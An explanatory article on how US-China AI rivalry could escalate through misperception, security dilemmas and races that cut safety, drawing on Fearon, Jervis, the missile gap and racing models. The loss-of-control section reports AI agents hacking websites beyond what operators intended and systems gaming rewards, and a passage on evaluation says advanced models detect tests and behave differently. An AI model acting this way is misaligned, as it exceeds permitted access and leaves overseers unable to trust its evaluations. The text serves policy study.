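# How AI rivalry between the United States and China could escalate by miscalculation, and why neither can contain the risks alone

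## The US–China AI rivalry and the ways a crisis can escalate

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, AI has become part of their wider contest for economic and military power. Some researchers and officials worry that the contest could end in a crisis or a war that neither government wants. One side might misread the other's progress, skimp on safety to keep up, attack the other's AI programme, or mistake an accident for an attack.

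None of this has happened. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were cordial when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported open disputes over AI chips and export controls, the rules requiring a licence to sell specified goods abroad.

### Who competes, and for what

In the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta dominate frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), published in a newsletter on Chinese technology. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want. In China, Huawei and Cambricon make AI chips, and companies such as Baidu and Zhipu build models. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put civilian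 technology to military use. "The United States" and "China" are therefore shorthand for many actors with different aims. For example, a chipmaker may want to export technology that a defence ministry wants to keep at home.

The commercial contest is over customers and over whose models other people's products run on. Chinese developers compete partly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report by two committee chairmen, found such models already in wide use across the American economy and attributed this to their low cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance. The chairmen also alleged that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.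 The chairmen called open-weight release a deliberate state strategy to make the rest of the world dependent, and compared it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked.

In the military part of the rivalry, each country wants an advantage in a possible war. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study from a Washington think tank, described Beijing's goal of building a "world-class military" by mid-century, partly through "intelligentization", the integration of AI and other new technologies across the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor the security side of trade with China, gave more recent detail in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission found that PLA exercises in 2026 had used AI to recognise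 targets, distribute fire among them and support commanders' decisions, according to SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, an Arabic summary by Syria's state news agency. It also reported that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which cited the broadcaster CNBC. The American military has similar ambitions. Its Project Maven, begun in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video.

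The third contest is for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, which no one has yet built. Those who expect it soon reason that once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems will help build a better one, and progress will accelerate sharply. Whoever builds superintelligence first might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how the idea of a race to superintelligence took hold in the United States. In 2024 the same congressional commission urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level general AI. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall et al. doubt that China is running the same race, at least for now. They also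 cite sceptics who doubt that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Some think a rival's countermeasures could blunt even a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead.

The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This can be misleading, because an American official who speaks of a dialogue on SI may mean chatbots and drones as well as machines more intelligent than humans.

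The risks a government will take in the AI rivalry may depend on which contest it believes it is in. In the commercial contest, both countries can profit from selling AI, and a company that loses customers this year can win them back. Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss, but rival powers have often accepted a rough balance for decades. If those who believe in superintelligence are right, the race to build it could have a single, permanent winner, and fear of losing could justify risks that no government would take for market share. All three contests draw on the same chips and engineers, and often the same models. An export control meant to slow the PLA's targeting software therefore also deprives Chinese start-ups of computing power, and officials in Beijing have to guess which effect was intended.

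### Misperception, miscalculation and the security dilemma

A misperception is a false belief about a rival's strength, intentions or actions. A miscalculation is a decision that has unwanted results because it rested on a wrong estimate. The two often occur together, but a government can hold a false belief for years without acting on it, and can also miscalculate by misjudging its own side. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to keep Britain out of the coming war, but he went along with a mobilisation plan that depended on seizing Liège in Belgium, a country Britain had a treaty commitment to defend.

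Two governments can also end up fighting without badly misjudging each other. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Suppose one state builds up its forces because it feels exposed. Its neighbour cannot be sure the new forces are only for defence, or will stay that way under the next leader, so it builds too. The first state takes that build-up as a sign of hostile intent and adds more. Both may be acting sensibly on what they know, yet they end up less secure than before.

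The recent history of AI chips partly follows this pattern. The US government restricted sales to China, partly to keep advanced computing from the PLA. Chinese institutions invested in domestic chips and looked for ways around the restrictions, including remote access to Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route. The workarounds look to Washington like evidence that the controls are needed, but Beijing can see each new rule as evidence that the United States means to keep China down.

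Whether this is a true security dilemma depends on what each side wants, which cannot be inferred from the sequence of moves alone. If both governments mainly seek safety, restraint and reassurance should calm the spiral. If one seeks dominance, its rival's restraint gives it an opening, and firmness is the better policy. Much of the disagreement over AI policy towards China is about which case applies.

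### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Its seriousness depends on which thresholds the participants care about, and one side may care a great deal about a threshold that the other is unaware of.

Escalation is deliberate when a government intends to intensify a conflict, but that government can still miscalculate the consequences. In the First World War, Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning, hoping to cripple the British war economy. Its leaders knew they were escalating, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than they had expected.

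Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but does not realise that the act crosses a line. In the autumn of 1950, for example, United Nations forces under American command drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and pushed on into the North. American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would fight, but the signals were too subtle, and they did not realise that the Americans had missed them. Chinese troops then entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

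Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force chose to raid Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities.

These cases call for different remedies. Threats may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but they do nothing to stop one that does not realize it is escalating. That government needs to know which acts its rival would find intolerable, and the rival may be reluctant to tell it, since explaining why can mean admitting a weakness. The main protections against accidents are technical safeguards and a fast, credible way to explain what went wrong.

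Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argued in *Wars are not accidents* (2024) that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation, and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and US policymakers chose not to retaliate. In 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers but did not start a war between Washington and Tehran. This record is a good reason not to assume that every AI incident will escalate, but it is less reassuring about miscalculation. Leaders on both sides authorised the fighting in Korea, yet the American advance rested on a wrong estimate of what China would do. Restraint also requires time and some idea of what has happened, and leaders may have little of either after an attack by software of unknown origin.

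### War, loss of control and misuse

Discussions of "AI risk" between the two countries often conflate three dangers with different causes. The first is war between the states, in which governments or their armed forces do the harm. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The third is misuse by terrorists, criminals or other third parties, who might use AI to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

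Loss of control is the least familiar of these. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. The worry is greatest for AI agents, which carry out many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. The Straits Times cited OpenAI's admission in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Operators can contain a failure on that scale. Whether a much more capable system could permanently escape control is disputed. Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously, but they quote a 2023 review of the evidence whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

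These dangers can make one another worse. A race between states may shorten safety testing and so make loss of control more likely. An AI agent that has escaped human control may enter the other country's infrastructure and look like a military intruder. A terrorist group may deliberately stage an intrusion that looks the same. But a measure that addresses one danger can leave the others in place. A government can still order a perfectly obedient AI system to attack, and software can still fail after a peace treaty is signed.

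Loss of control is the clearest danger that the two governments share. Neither gains if its own AI systems stop obeying it, and officials on both sides have named the danger in similar terms. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Shortly before, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command, as Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported.

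The United States and China share much of the risk from third parties misusing AI. The Straits Times listed infrastructure hacking and help with bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, though the list is the newspaper's wording, not an agreed text. A pathogen would threaten both populations, but hacking is less certain to be a shared risk because a government may tolerate criminals who target only its rival.

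War is a shared danger in a weaker sense. Both governments would lose from a war, yet each prepares to win one and gains bargaining power from the other's fear of it. They can also agree that a danger exists and still disagree about the remedy. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

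### Two meanings of "containment"

Chinese officials use "containment" to mean American efforts to hold China back, and export controls on chips are the leading example. In writing on AI safety, the word means keeping a hazardous capability from spreading or a malfunctioning system from doing harm. Unilateral containment, in this second sense, is one country's attempt to do this without the other's agreement.

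The two goals are easy to confuse because the same policy can serve both. Limiting chip exports may slow the PLA, and it may also reduce the number of places where someone could train a dangerous model. But success at one goal does not guarantee success at the other. The US-China commission judged that China still has much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export restrictions. Even if that is right, the restrictions cannot prevent an accident in an American laboratory or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

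The confusion also makes diplomacy harder. Chinese officials may see a US proposal to stop a dangerous capability from spreading as another attempt to hold their country back, and sometimes they will be right. The CNAS study recommended that Washington constrain China's progress in military AI and also negotiate with Beijing to reduce the technology's risks. A government can pursue both aims, but it has to expect the other side to judge its offers to negotiate in light of the constraints.

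### The evidence available

AI has not yet caused an escalation between the United States and China, so any estimate of how likely it is to do so is a judgement rather than a measurement. Four kinds of indirect evidence can inform that judgement.

Theory can show how a bad outcome could follow from plausible motives. The CNAS study, for example, set out five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of war:

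- improvements that add up to a Chinese military edge
- effects on decisions and information
- uncrewed autonomous systems
- intelligence and surveillance
- command and communications

A list like this tells planners where to look, and leaves open how likely each path is.

Simulations put people or AI models in the position of leaders in an invented crisis. Researchers can repeat a situation that has happened only once or never, but the players know, or may guess, that nothing real is at stake.

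Historical analogies draw on decisions that people actually made under fear, but writers can pick the crisis that suits their argument. They can cite the outbreak of war in 1914 to show that states blunder into war, or the Cuban missile crisis to show restraint. Neither crisis involved software that copies itself, acts within seconds and doesn't show which country it belongs to.

The incidents and diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence about the risk of escalation. AI agents have broken into systems that their operators never meant them to touch, and the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of such events. Part of the chain of events that people fear has therefore occurred, but it has not reached the stage where one nuclear power blames the other and responds with force.

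Two House chairmen write that Beijing uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent. They may have good grounds for this, some of them in a classified annex. But their official report is strong evidence only of what influential members of Congress believe about China, and weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders intend.

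## Why each side misjudges the other's strength and intentions

Intelligence agencies can count a rival's bombers and missile silos in satellite photographs, and they know roughly what each weapon can do. A rival's AI is much harder to assess. A photograph of a data centre shows how large the building is and how much cooling it has, but not which models run inside or how good they are.

### Why AI strength is hard to estimate

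*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines the competition for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the collection with the University of Pennsylvania. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that nuclear treaties could rely on inspection because missiles are visible and countable. Progress in AI is harder to inspect because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and the owners can copy code, hide it or disclose only what suits them. Private companies do most of the leading work, so even their own government may not know exactly what they have.

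The models on sale are an unreliable guide to a country's strength, because a developer may have a better one that it has not released. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in the same collection that around 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months. By 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. A rival has to guess how far the public models lag behind the private ones, and the lag can change without notice. A state that has stolen a model may also be far stronger than its laboratories' published work suggests. Brundage cites RAND specialists who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

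Benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to test their models, are less informative than their precise scores suggest. A model may do well because similar problems appeared in its training data, or badly because the testers gave it poor tools. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. They also report that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

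Military usefulness is harder still to judge. A high score in programming is weak evidence of how well a model would cope with jammed radios, decoys and an enemy trying to deceive it. The PLA has used AI in exercises, but exercises follow a plan and involve no enemy fire. Some uses cannot be rehearsed realistically. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, points out in the RAND collection that nobody could test in the real world an AI-planned strike meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. A government may also be wrong about its own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

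Experts with access to the same public information disagree widely about how quickly AI will advance. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Part of the difference comes from differing definitions, but two hostile intelligence services, each with its own secrets, could easily disagree as much.

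### How mutual optimism can lead to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational governments would ever fight. War destroys things both could have kept, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war.

In his example, two players divide $100. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. But if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

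A general condition follows from the same reasoning. Treat the whole stake as 1. Let pA and pB be each side's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let cA and cB be each side's costs of fighting, as a share of the stake. Fighting is worth pA − cA to side A and pB − cB to side B. A peaceful division has to give each side at least that much, and the two shares can add up only to 1. No division satisfies both if

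pA + pB − 1 > cA + cB

The left-hand side measures mutual optimism. Only one country can win, so accurate estimates of each country's chance of winning would add up to 1, and anything above that is error. The right-hand side is what both countries would save by not fighting.

Suppose each side puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and its costs at 0.1. Mutual optimism is 0.30, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.20, so no deal is possible because each side insists on at least 0.55 of the stake. If both estimates fall to 0.55, mutual optimism drops to 0.10. Each side will then settle for 0.45, and both would accept any division between 45:55 and 55:45 instead of fighting. A deal becomes possible because each side is slightly less confident, even though neither has become friendlier or weaker.

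Because the costs of war are measured as a share of the stake, they shrink as the stake grows. If both sides decide that the prize is worth twice as much but expect the same damage from a war, their costs fall from 0.1 to 0.05 each. If each side puts its chance of winning at 0.55, only an even split would then satisfy both. A belief that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance could raise the perceived stake in a crisis over AI in this way.

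Nuclear weapons make mutual optimism less likely to cause a war. Mutual optimism can never exceed 1, the value it takes when both sides are certain of victory. If the combined losses from a war would exceed the value of everything at stake, as they would in almost any large nuclear war, no amount of optimism makes that war attractive. Mutual optimism is therefore more worrying in a limited conflict that each side expects to win with few losses, such as a naval blockade or a campaign of cyberattacks, because such a conflict can escalate.

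The two governments could, in principle, compare their secret information and agree on the odds, but Fearon's main point is that they have good reasons not to. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better settlement, while a state that reveals its real plans helps its enemy prepare. With cyber weapons, for example, the most convincing way for a state to prove that it can break into a network is to do it, but then the owner repairs the flaw. Talking is easier, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but a bluffing government will give the same assurances as an honest one. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are easier to believe, partly because they risk war.

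Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in north-east Asia and knew how far its own little-tested army had improved. It could hardly explain this to the Russians without losing part of the advantage. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to fight.

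Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If he is right, explaining why a particular dispute ended in war would be like explaining why a coin came up heads. Washington and Beijing keep secrets about AI and have reasons to mislead each other. In Gartzke's view, that makes war possible but leaves the outcome partly to chance.

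Fearon's other leading explanation for war is that states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, and this may be a bigger problem than private information. It matters most when one state expects to grow much stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this distrust as the greater danger as superintelligence approaches.

### Misreading intentions

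A government can judge a rival's strength correctly and still be wrong about what that rival will fight for. In another version of Fearon's model, states A and B agree on who would probably win a war, but A does not know how much B would suffer to defend its position. The more A takes, the more it gains if B gives way, but the more likely B is to fight. Under a wide range of conditions, A's best choice carries some risk of war. Washington faces a similar choice when it tightens export controls, because it cannot be sure which restriction would provoke a much harsher Chinese response.

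A country can warn its rival, but the rival may not believe it. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

In Fearon's account, leaders reason perfectly from what they know, but Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, studied how real leaders go wrong. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. He thought this was sometimes reasonable, because evidence about another government is usually ambiguous and nobody can interpret it without some prior theory. But it means the same event can strengthen opposite beliefs. An American official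 who thinks China wants to dominate the world may see a free Chinese AI model as a bid to make other countries dependent, while a colleague who thinks China wants economic growth may see it as an ordinary attempt to win customers.

Jervis also found that governments tend to see a rival as more united and calculating than it is. On 30 April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, tightened its rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply. Marina Zhang (2026), in an article published by the University of Technology Sydney, treated the rule as one of several moves the two governments were making to stake out positions before a summit. It may have been, but a regulator can also act for its own reasons, and officials in Beijing would find it hard to tell the difference.

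Jervis also found that leaders assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If American officials believe everyone can see that their chip controls are defensive, Chinese anger at the controls looks to them like a sign of aggressive plans. Chinese officials can make the same mistake about their own military exercises, which they regard as defensive.

AI also makes defence harder to distinguish from attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them, or exploit them in someone else's system. In 1978 Jervis identified this kind of ambiguity as one factor that worsens a security dilemma. Kreps applies his argument to AI and concludes, unusually, that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster development could be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress.

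Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments will be able to see published test results and the scale of computing in use. She admits that a state that discloses more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage objects that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Fast development in secret would combine that danger with governments' inability to see what their rivals can do.

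### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models. People disagree about whether the Chinese state is driving a national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued that China was not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that China's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They said the government was instead using its AI+ Initiative to spread existing AI across the economy, because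 it wanted to move away from growth based on cheap exports. In later work, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race narrative "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds evidence from Chinese documents. The AI+ plan contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a single endpoint. In the party newspaper *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer's reporter is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so the article is not an independent check on his claims, but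 the documents are public.

The article also describes who gains from the idea of a race. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Technology companies have since invoked China to argue against safety rules and for military contracts. Some people who say there is a race clearly believe it, and their interest in the claim does not make it false, but that interest is a reason to ask for better evidence.

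Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that the Cold War comparison comes in large part from officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argued that the contest is not a race and that, if it were, it would not be worth running.

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, against the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. But Chinese companies could matter without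 leading. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably be in a good position to follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence.

Some Americans go further and say a race is already under way. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of *Situational Awareness*, that there was a race to AGI and that China was still very much in it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described the race as "barely controlled". Both may be right about where the rivalry is heading, but evidence that China could compete does not show that its government has decided to.

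Public documents could also be misleading. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a government that was racing might publish dull plans about factories and hospitals. But a Chinese project on that scale would need a large share of the country's limited supply of advanced chips, and Transformer found no concerted state effort to pool computing power.

On the public evidence up to spring 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese state. His case is less reassuring about the future, because China has several capable companies that want AGI and Beijing could change course quickly. Rendall and colleagues think it may feel forced to do so if Americans keep acting as though the race had already begun.

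### How Beijing reads American policy

The Chinese complaint about containment comes from the top of the government. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, according to state news agency Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Five months earlier, when Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused it of trying to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony".

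Such statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Xi had a reason to blame foreigners for slow growth, and a foreign ministry has reasons to sound aggrieved. But American officials have given the Chinese reading some support. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible. The Trump administration began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

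The plan came out while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one session said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by an American who was present, but it shows how a slogan written for American voters can weaken the Chinese officials and scientists whom Washington would most like to succeed.

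A Chinese analyst who took the slogan as a plan to build superintelligence would also be mistaken. Trump's advisers have disagreed about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI systems to use American chips than for China to develop its own. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either.

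### The missile gap

The United States has seriously misjudged a rival's technology before. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The United States had no ICBM in service. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 10 ICBMs ready at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 a year or two after that.

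Public estimates went higher. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the "missile gap" as a theme of his 1960 campaign for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

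Inside the government, the Air Force generally gave the highest estimates. It ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of them. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to give lower estimates. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had not found large numbers of Soviet missiles. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he did not want to reveal what they could see. In February 1960 the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961.

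Spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, settled the question. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. Even that was too high, because the Soviet Union had about four ICBMs in service, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The United States was ahead by then, with dozens of ICBMs, missiles on submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers.

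Kennedy had meanwhile begun to expand the American arsenal. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and built 41 submarines to carry Polaris missiles. Congress, the armed services and the manufacturers all wanted more weapons, so the false estimates were not the only cause. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

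In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was, exposing Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he was partly trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built a large ICBM force, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

The missile gap is a poor example of war through mutual optimism, because the Americans overestimated the Soviet Union. This made them more pessimistic about a war and, in Fearon's terms, easier to satisfy with a settlement. Their mistake led to an arms build-up. Russia's overconfidence in 1904 is a better guide to how misjudged strength can start a war. The parallel between the missile gap and AI is still tempting, particularly for those who think that companies have exaggerated the Chinese threat as the Air Force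 exaggerated the Soviet one.

Better photographs could also correct the error about missiles. Once the cameras covered enough territory, analysts could count the launchers, and they already knew what a missile could do. Better photographs of data centres would improve estimates of computing power but would not show how good the models are. In some ways AI is more open than the Soviet missile force was, because foreigners can pay to use many American models and can download Chinese ones. But they can test only what developers choose to release. A government may also have little time to correct a wrong estimate, because a developer with enough computing power can deploy a new model across many data centres within days, whereas the Soviet Union needed years to build launchers.

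## How fear of falling behind becomes a race that cuts safety

A government may rush its AI programme even when it knows that rushing is dangerous. If its rival is going to rush anyway, caution could leave it behind and still exposed to the rival's mistakes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can describe this problem in two ways, with different remedies.

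### Two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which some writers on AI call a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint if the other restrains, but prefers to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a deer, though any of them can desert to catch a hare alone.

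These numbers show what each outcome is worth to one of the two states:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. Promises alone will not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise if it expected the other to keep its own. The two would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on a penalty for cheating.

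Swapping the top two numbers turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each state now prefers to restrain if its rival does, but restraining alone is still the worst result, so each has to judge the probability, p, that the other will restrain. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only if p is more than two-thirds. If each government puts p at 0.6, it values restraint at 2.4 and racing at 2.6. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious.

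A state also has to consider what its rival believes about it. American officials might want restraint and be sure that Chinese officials want it too. But if the Americans think Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at only 60 percent, they should expect Beijing to race, and therefore race too. A slogan about dominance could be enough to start such a race, even if nobody in Washington takes it literally.

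The more both states fear the outcome of a mutual race, the less trust each needs to choose restraint. If a mutual race were worth only 1 to each state instead of 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever p, the probability a state assigns to the other's restraint, was above one-half, so a belief of 0.6 would be enough.

Nobody can measure the real payoffs, and researchers assume very different ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies develop AI over many rounds. In each round, a company earns 2.0 if both develop unsafely but only 1.0 if both develop safely. Neither game in the table gives a higher payoff for being unsafe together than for being safe together. Unsafe development also makes a company's progress 50% faster, but at the end the winner may suffer a setback, which is more likely if it took risks earlier. Frontier language models that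 played the game tended towards extreme strategies, while people varied more.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

States can choose how careful to be, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work on AI races starts from.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, and loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3. The less capable team wins by taking more risk, and everyone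 then faces an 80 percent chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

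s = μ/(en)

with a ceiling of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises, and as the number of teams rises. It increases with μ, because a high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking and cutting corners gains a team little.

The model has similar formulas for cases in which teams know more. With μ set at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
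|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
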